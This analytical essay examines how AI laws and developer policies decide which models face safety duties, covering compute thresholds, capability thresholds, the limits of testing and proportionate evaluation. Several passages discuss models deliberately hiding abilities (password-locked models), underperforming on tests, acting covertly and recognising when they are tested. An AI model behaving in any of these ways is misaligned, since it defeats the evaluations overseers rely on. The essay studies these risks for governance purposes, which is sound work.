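California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must all publish certain information when they release such a model. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

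The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with training costs of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, the amended act uses 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

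The states' threshold is ten times the EU's, so fewer models exceed it. The 70-billion-parameter model would need a compute-equivalent gain of about 16 to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which is near the top of the range Heim and Koessler cite. Neither state law gives a regulator a power like the Commission's to designate a smaller model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

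The lack of flexibility has some advantages. A developer in California can tell from two numbers whether the heavier duties apply, and no official can add a developer to the list because its model has become unpopular. But officials also can't add a developer when there are good reasons to do so.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, when the EU's duties had not started and President Biden's executive order still required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They never claimed that computation measures risk. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

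1. Governments cannot examine every model closely, so they need a cheap way to choose which ones to examine.
2. They have to choose early, preferably before release, while there is still time to prevent harm.
3. Tested capabilities and estimates of risk are better guides to danger, but they are expensive and come late. The number of users comes later still.
4. Training computation is a worse guide, but it is cheap, early and related to risk.
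5. Governments should therefore use computation to decide which models to examine, and use the results of the examination to decide what safeguards to require.

The conclusion follows only if the examination is fairly light, because then examining a harmless model by mistake does not matter much and a crude filter is good enough. The same filter would be indefensible if crossing the threshold meant a year's delay. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to begin at the threshold, but only if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

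Their argument also applies more to false alarms than to misses. If the compute filter flags a harmless model, the examination will correct the mistake, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is not examined, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The main objections all concern models that the filter could miss.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a sixteenth in three years, more developers will reach that ability without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual, so regulators can adjust. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that the largest developers usually get there first, which gives everyone else time to study the ability before it spreads.

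The reply is reasonable, but DeepSeek shows how short that time can be. OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose main training used only a third of the EU's compute threshold. That left only four months to study a new kind of model before anyone could download R1's weights.

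In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total excludes the teacher's training but includes the computation used to generate training text that is not publicly accessible, even text the developer discards.

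When a model below the compute threshold (the student) was distilled from one above it (the teacher), the usual reply is that the teacher has already been examined. That examination helps if the student can do nothing that the teacher could not. But the student may lack the teacher's safeguards, and it may be free to download even if the developer kept the teacher on its own servers. A legislature can write distilled models into the law. New York's 2025 bill, as first passed, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for them cost more than $5 million.

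**Reasoning at run time.** A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 1,000, and none of that computation counts as training compute. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same puzzle games varied widely even though its training compute was the same for all of them.

Training a model to reason well takes computation, which counts as training compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count because it used so little computation. That advice is now outdated. By xAI's account, Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much computation for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as for its initial training. The EU's cumulative total and California's law both include such training, but neither can include the computation customers later use for longer answers. Training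 compute therefore captures a smaller share of what makes reasoning models capable.

**Small specialised models.** Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion units of genetic code. The formula gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is over the Commission's lower threshold, but Evo 2 does not meet the other half of the test because it generates DNA rather than language, images or video. Its developers thought misuse likely enough that they left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

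Heim and Koessler answer that other laws should deal with specialised models, and that a threshold can be specific to a field. Biden's order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But somebody has to suspect a field before setting a special threshold for it, as happened with biology. Nobody can do this for a danger that nobody has thought of, and such dangers were the reason for using a general measure like computation.

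The objection about reasoning at run time seems the most serious of the four, because changing the compute threshold doesn't address it. A lower threshold would cover more of the efficient and distilled models, along with many harmless ones, but people would still improve models after training.

Other measures could supplement training compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research service, examines using how widely a model has spread. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users. This would help with harms that appear only when millions of people rely on the same model, but not with harm from one person using a model that hardly anyone else uses for a dangerous project.

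### Regulating the developer instead

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating their models one at a time. A developer might come under the law once it spent, for instance, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Governments already supervise banks this way, examining how a bank makes loans in general rather than waiting for a particular loan to look dangerous.

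The proposal to place duties on the company has clear advantages when a model's risks are unknown. Much depends on the company's habits, such as whether it investigates odd results, protects its model weights from theft and listens to employees who raise concerns. Some dangers also arise before release, when staff use a new model internally. A duty on the company covers both without anyone having to decide when one model ends and the next begins.

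It would also close part of the gap in the worked example. If a large developer had made the 70-billion-parameter model, the developer would owe the same general duties at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10²⁶. If someone discovered a new way to enhance the model a year later, the developer would still have to respond, whatever the official compute total.

A $1 billion spending threshold would miss small companies that make dangerous models. More of them will be able to do so as algorithms improve, and someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars will never reach the threshold. Company size is also a proxy for risk, as is the tonnage that determines a manufacturer's duties under EU chemicals law. Spending has an advantage over revenue, which California and New York use, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a huge model before it has any customers.

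California and New York already combine the two approaches, but they apply the heavier duties only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the compute test. Those duties therefore don't apply to a high-revenue company whose model took little compute to train, or to a low-revenue company with a huge model. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover both companies, and it would make sense to match the duties to the test. A large company could owe general duties for everything it makes, such as keeping records and following up reports of unexpected abilities. A small company that trained an unusually large model would owe a notification and an examination of that model.

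Neither company size nor training compute can determine how strict the safeguards for a particular model should be. Two companies of the same size may use the same amount of compute and produce one model that can plan a cyberattack and another that cannot. A regulator needs evidence about the models themselves to set different safeguards for them.

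## Can tested capabilities set the duty?

A capability threshold can distinguish between two models trained with the same amount of computation, because it depends on what each can do in tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written policies with such thresholds. Anthropic's dates from 2023, so there is some experience of how well these thresholds work.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

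A developer sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. An attacker would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and spread it. Most amateurs would fail at one of these steps, perhaps because they lack practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. The developer identifies the ability that would remove this obstacle, in this case guiding an amateur through the laboratory work. It then designs a test for that ability and decides in advance which safeguards a model that has it will need.

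Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains a threshold of this kind. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters on dangerous questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of the model's weights.

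OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds so that testers know when a model is approaching one.

OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for new kinds of weapons. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model only with last month's could release a series of models, each slightly more helpful to an attacker than the one before, without crossing the threshold.

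Some thresholds depend on more than a model's capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. It applies only when people rely heavily on a model and give it extensive access to sensitive systems. A model could cross this threshold because a company's staff started trusting it with more work, even if its test scores stayed the same.

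### How much help is too much?

The word "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

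Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what people want to limit. But estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They therefore suggest choosing an acceptable level of risk, using it to help work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then testing mainly for those abilities.

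A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a government will accept an increase of at most 1 in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Experts believe that five amateurs try each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. If a model multiplies each amateur's chance by *k*, the limit is roughly:

5 × (1/10,000) × (*k* − 1) ≤ 1/1,000, so *k* ≤ 3

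A model would then cross the capability threshold if it more than tripled an amateur's chance of success. If 50 amateurs try each year instead of five, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.2 times that chance, which hardly any useful model could meet. Nobody knows the real number of attempts, so the threshold is partly a guess.

The calculation is still useful because critics can see which guess to dispute. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. In this example, a developer could more than double the permitted help just by assuming five amateurs instead of 50.

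*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that developers rarely explain how much risk they accept. It graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

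These grades measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company that tests its models well but writes a vague policy would score badly. Several companies have also revised their policies since. But written promises matter more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own policy. If a developer has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", it would be hard to show that it broke that promise.

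### Unlisted harms and missed abilities

Capability thresholds cover only the harms that someone thought to list, and companies' lists differ. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that became dangerously good at changing people's minds might therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI.

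Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although the company had noticed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills months earlier. A developer can therefore respond to a danger outside its thresholds, but it then sets the duty by its own judgement.

Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. One way to look for such risks is to let skilled testers explore a model without telling them which harm to look for. That would improve the list of known risks but wouldn't complete it. The European Environment Agency distinguishes uncertainty, where a harm is known but its probability isn't, from ignorance, where the harm itself is unknown. Capability thresholds help with uncertainty but do very little about ignorance.

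Even for a listed harm, a negative test shows only that the testers did not bring the ability out. How reassuring this is depends on how good they are at eliciting abilities. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *q* be the probability that the testers would find it if it were there. If they never report an ability that is absent, the probability that the model has the ability despite a negative result is:

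*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the testers start out thinking that the ability is as likely as not, so *p* is 50 percent.

| Chance that the testers would find the ability | Chance that the model has it after a negative test |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Weak testing barely changes the estimate, and the results of a weak test and a strong one can look identical in a published report. Anthropic's record of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from October 2024, more than two years after Kojima's paper, that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, but it began to track such gaps.

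Researchers can estimate *q* by hiding an ability on purpose and then trying to recover it. In 2024 a team led by Ryan Greenblatt trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that nobody knows about.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ability nobody could rule out

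Tests can miss abilities, so one option is to require safeguards whenever testers cannot rule an ability out. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

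Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. In one small trial, people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent.

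Such a ratio is hard to translate into a risk of attack, so Anthropic had good reason to be unsure. Someone whose plan scores two and a half times as high is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to make a weapon, since they still have to do the laboratory work.

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the evidence about it was close enough to the threshold to worry the testers, not merely because they could not rule the ability out. The judges in *Pfizer* accepted this kind of incomplete evidence. A rule requiring extra safeguards unless someone proved the ability absent would cover every model, because no test can prove that. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day with its ordinary safeguards.

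The burden was also fairly light, since the filters targeted a narrow set of questions about weapons. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on ordinary traffic, the refusal rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points and computation by about 24 percent. Biologists will be annoyed when legitimate questions are blocked, and the extra computation costs money, but most customers would hardly notice the filters. On Alexy's scale, plausible evidence of a serious harm clearly justifies a light duty.

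The same rule would place a much greater burden on developers of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can often train away its refusals. If the developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the only comparable safeguard may be to keep the weights private, which for some developers means giving up the product. A regulator that applied this rule to open-weight models would need firmer evidence than Anthropic had in 2025.

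Another argument for requiring safeguards under doubt concerns incentives. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One spends $2 million on testing and finds the danger, while the other spends $20,000 and finds nothing. If only a positive result triggers the safeguards, only the careful company has to pay for them. If doubt is enough, the careless company needs safeguards too, until it tests its model properly. This rule is reasonable as long as the developer can remove the doubt by investigating.

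The incentive is weaker where safeguards cost less than good tests. A developer might then apply safeguards to every model and stop testing, so nobody would learn how dangerous its models were.

### When testing no longer settles the question

Developers are finding it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

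Outside testers had similar trouble. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) reported that the tasks could not provide one and that it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

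Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

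Both have a point, but a second change matters more for capability thresholds in general. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. Such an argument can include evidence that no single test can provide. But requiring one makes the duty harder to predict and enforce, and Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment is.

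A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible reason. If a normal year of progress were equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computation, a year at twice that rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

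*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because the assessment is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

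Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

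Reviewers can also agree with a developer that a model's risk is low but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk from misaligned models was low, but acknowledged that models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the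 evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It is still useful evidence that a finding of low risk may depend mostly on what models cannot yet do.

### Tests for the EU's systemic-risk duties

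A regulator could also use tests to decide which developers owe the heavier duties. Under the AI Act, training computation only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests measuring these capabilities more directly.

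The study's method starts from the observation that models which do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others. It takes scores from tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and uses a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to find weights that combine them into one measure of capability. A model has high-impact capabilities if it reaches the level of a chosen reference model, which is GPT-4o in the study's example. A model that does badly on individual tests can skip the rest, which saves money.

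Basing duties on tested capabilities would catch a very capable model that was trained with little compute and that a compute threshold misses. It would also give developers a reason to do badly on the tests on purpose, so the study includes measures against that. Commercial pressure might also discourage it, since a company that wants customers will not want to publish poor scores.

A general capability score is weak evidence about particular dangers, though. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that coding tests would not assess biological abilities effectively. Vanschoren's companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), therefore proposes a dual trigger that combines general capability with tests for specific harmful behaviour. A model with middling general ability might still be willing and able to help with a cyberattack.

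Safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren would run them in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take cheap tests for general capability, manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to detailed tests for dangers such as biological weapons only if it scored above a minimum, showed a warning sign or was meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics.

This is a sensible way to save money, but it partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger. A model with mediocre general scores and unusual knowledge of pathogens could miss the tests that would reveal the danger. Adding a few cheap biology questions to the first tier would help in that case, but not with dangers nobody has foreseen. Vanschoren accepts that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and also wants human testers and monitoring after release.

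### How quickly a test result ages

Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the tests and the reference model every six months. METR's measurements give some idea of how much can change in that time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months, the horizon of the leading models would therefore have grown by a factor of:

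2^(*t*/3.6)

This gives about 3.2 for six months and about 10 for a year. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at tasks that take a person 24 hours, and the best model in January can do eight-hour tasks, which leaves a threefold safety margin. If the trend continues, the best new model in July will be able to do tasks of about 25 hours and will cross the threshold.

| Safety margin of today's best model | Time until a new model is likely to use it up |
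|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 5.7 months |
| 5 times | 8.4 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |

The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in each. But a systematic error in estimating how long people need for the tasks could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. A margin that looks threefold might then last only six weeks, or as long as ten months. The trend is also based on software tasks, and abilities that depend on laboratory work may grow much more slowly.

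The factor of 3.2 compares the best model in January with the best model in July. January's model still has the same weights in July, so it should get about the same score on the same test with the same set-up. Its owner has no reason to repeat the test merely because six months have passed.

Better elicitation can still make January's result outdated, as new software did to GPT-5.6 Sol's first scores on the puzzle games. These improvements come in jumps when somebody has an idea, so a growth rate for new models cannot predict them.

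Suppose in April someone writes scaffolding that doubles the time horizon of January's model, from 8 hours to 16. The model is still below the 24-hour threshold, but its margin has shrunk by half. The same scaffolding might raise July's model from 25 hours to about 50. Or it might add nothing, because developers often build successful techniques into their next models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. A regulator that added the full effect of the scaffolding to the growth between models could therefore count the same improvement twice.

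A developer should test each substantially new model, however recently it tested the last one. It makes sense to retest an unchanged model when someone finds a technique that works much better than those in the original test.

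## How much testing is proportionate before release?

When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, a regulator can reasonably start by asking the developer to test it. A duty to test is lighter than a ban, so it needs less evidence to justify it. But there is always another test to run, and each one costs money and takes time. A regulator with unlimited power to order tests could therefore keep a model off the market as effectively as by banning it.

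Mougan and colleagues therefore apply the three-step proportionality test to the testing itself. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that their article does not bind the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Still, half of the article's 22 authors work for the AI Office or the Commission's research service, so it is a good guide to how European officials approach the problem.

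### Information and burden

A test is suitable if it gives enough information about a particular risk. Suppose a regulator worries that criminals will use a model to break into companies' computers. Mougan and colleagues would want the test to be realistic, so the model should get the same messy, incomplete information a real hacker has. The test should be sensitive enough to tell a better model from a slightly worse one, which is impossible if every model scores zero or every model scores 100 percent. It should be specific to the risk, so a general programming exam would not be suitable. It should also be rigorous, which means, among other things, that repeating it gives about the same result.

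A suitable test is necessary only if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, as well as intrusions such as interrupting a service or giving testers access to sensitive parts of the model.

Suppose someone could score the information from a test out of 100, and the regulator wanted a score of at least 40:

| Test | Cost | Information | Result |
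|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | 30 | Unsuitable, because it reveals too little |
| B | €10,000 | 50 | Necessary for this level of information |
| C | €20,000 | 45 | Unnecessary, because B costs less and reveals more |
| D | €100,000 | 70 | Necessary for this level of information |

Tests B and D lie on a Pareto frontier, where getting more information always requires a greater burden. The regulator chooses a point on this frontier at the balancing step. One method can give several points, since testers can add questions, provide better tools or let the model work for longer.

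More expensive testing does not always produce more information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model whose success rate on hacking tasks hardly improved with a much bigger token budget, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra spending helped on some hacking tasks but made no meaningful difference on a test of defensive skills. Before ordering a more expensive test, a regulator should have some evidence that it will reveal more.

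### Choosing a test without a risk estimate

The regulator would like to know the model's risk profile before choosing between B and D, but the testing is supposed to reveal that profile. Until the testing is done, the regulator can use early indicators. Besides the training data and the number of potential users, Mougan and colleagues suggest looking at the techniques the developer used, whether anyone will be able to download the model, and which other systems will include it.

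For example, a large collection of virus genomes in the training data would be a good reason to begin with biology tests. A plan to publish the weights would justify more thorough testing of every kind. Like training compute, these indicators are crude but good enough for choosing a first test.

The regulator should also consider how heavy the burden is for the particular developer and whether the developer caused the difficulty itself. If a company schedules its launch for a week after training ends, for example, its complaint that a four-week test is too slow should carry little weight.

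Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that need few resources, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the testers move on to harder, more realistic tasks until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues think the precautionary principle gives considerable reason to continue until then.

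### Three tests of hacking ability

They illustrate the method with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

The cheapest test is in *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024). It uses a version of Nginx, a common web server, in which competition organisers planted 14 flaws. The model gets the files that contain a flaw and up to 15 attempts to trigger it. Testing one model cost between about $1 and $327.

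*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find, exploit and repair 40 real flaws from 25 software systems. Organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485 for these flaws. Running each model cost less than $1,000, but people had to do the setup by hand, which took up to tens of hours for each system or task.

The largest test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. The model reads a description of each flaw and must write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. Experiments with 11 models required more than $40,000 in fees and 1,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

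Mougan and colleagues conclude that each of the three methods is the cheapest way to get some level of information. HonestCyberEval works as a screen because it gives the model so much help that failure is reassuring, though success is only a weak sign of danger. A regulator might require it first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

The case study was soon outdated. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, had already solved 13 of HonestCyberEval's 14 problems, so the test can reveal very little about the leading models of 2026. CyberGym remained useful for longer. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a security company's blog post, reports that the best single model scored 17.9 percent when CyberGym launched and that Claude Mythos scored 83.1 percent in April 2026, two months after Mougan and colleagues published their article. By June, Epoch AI's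 *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described the benchmark as essentially saturated, with the best models close to the highest possible score.

CyberGym can still measure weaker models, and it has a harder version in which the model gets no description of the flaw. But a law that named a particular test could soon require developers to pay for tests with predictable results. It would be better for the law to describe the information developers must provide and let the regulator update the list of tests.

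### A cheap screen before an expensive evaluation

A made-up example shows how much a good screen can save. Suppose 5 percent of models have a dangerous ability. A screen costs 1 unit per model, and a full evaluation costs 20 and is always right. The screen flags 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones. Only flagged models get the full evaluation. For 2,000 models, the results are:

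| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 95 | 380 | 475 |
| Cleared by the screen | 5 | 1,520 | 1,525 |
| All models | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The screen uses 2,000 units and the 475 full evaluations use 9,500, so the average is 5.75 units per model, compared with 20 if every model were fully evaluated. Of the 1,525 models that pass the screen, 5 (about 0.3 percent) are dangerous.

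These results depend on the screen bringing out what the models can do. If the testers use poor prompts or stop too early, the screen will miss more of the dangerous models:

| Dangerous models that the screen flags | Average cost per model | Dangerous share of cleared models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.75 | 0.3% |
| 60% | 5.40 | 2.6% |
| 30% | 5.10 | 4.4% |

In the last row, a cleared model is almost as likely to be dangerous as an untested one. The average cost has fallen because fewer models go on to the full evaluation. A regulator that looked only at spending and the number of flagged models might think the screen had improved.

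Large errors of this kind happen. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, runs a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the 2.5 million limit that AISI has used for shorter tasks. On CyberGym, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7 to 22.0 percent when Wang, Shi and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. The software used to run a model can also make it look incapable by causing it to refuse tasks it could do. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1 percent of the time in OpenAI's coding program, but only 0.37 percent in theirs.

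A screen can also fail by being so easy that every model passes, as may now be true of HonestCyberEval for leading models. Every model then needs the full evaluation as well, so testing takes an average of 21 units per model, which is more than it would take without the screen.

One remedy for missed dangers is to give the full evaluation to a random sample of the models that the screen clears. Checking 5 percent of them would add about 0.8 units to the average cost. If the screen were catching only 60 percent of dangerous models, the check would probably find about two dangerous models among the 78 it examined, and the regulator would know that something was wrong. The check would also help correct the guess that 5 percent of models are dangerous. However, it would work slowly if only a few dozen models came out each year.

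### What is a test result worth?

The table of four tests depends on someone being able to score information out of 100. But Mougan and colleagues regard it as an open problem how to measure informational value and weigh it against burden.

Statisticians have worked on it for a long time. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Dennis Lindley later measured how far an experiment reduces uncertainty, whatever is at stake. Another approach, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses, measures how much a result could reduce expected losses if people made the best possible use of it:

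value of a test = expected loss without the test − expected loss with the test

Expected loss is more useful to a regulator, but it depends on how bad the regulator thinks the harm would be. Suppose safeguards cost €2 million per model and prevent all harm. One regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause €100 million of harm on average. With no test, each model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is €5 million. That is more than the safeguards cost, so the regulator requires them for every model.

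With the good screen, only the flagged models need safeguards, at an average cost of €475,000 per model tested. The dangerous models it misses add €250,000 in expected harm, for a total of €725,000. The screen is therefore worth about €1.3 million per model, before subtracting its cost.

Suppose another regulator puts the harm at €10 billion. Even a model that the screen has cleared then carries an expected harm of about €33 million, so it makes sense to require the €2 million safeguards whatever the result. The screen is therefore worth nothing to this regulator, although it is just as accurate as before. It would become valuable again if the safeguards cost much more, for instance if they meant giving up plans to publish the weights.

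Regulators who agree on the numbers still have to decide how much risk to accept. If a unit in the screening example is €10,000, using the good screen instead of fully evaluating every model saves €57 million for each dangerous model it misses. Scientists can estimate that figure, but they have no special authority to decide whether the saving justifies missing a dangerous model. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the final choice requires a "normative judgment".

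Adjusting the amount of testing to the developer's size is also a problem, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. A university laboratory might be unable to afford a full evaluation at €200,000. But a company that has trained a model above the EU's higher compute threshold has probably spent well over $11 million, so the same evaluation would add less than about 2 percent to its costs. For such models, it is more reasonable to help a small developer with the testing than to give it an easier test.

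The most serious difficulty is harms that nobody has imagined. A test cannot be specific to such a harm, so letting experts explore a model freely would score badly on one of the four criteria. It might also score badly on rigour, since other experts would explore differently. A regulator that applied the criteria strictly could therefore reject the kind of testing most likely to find these harms.

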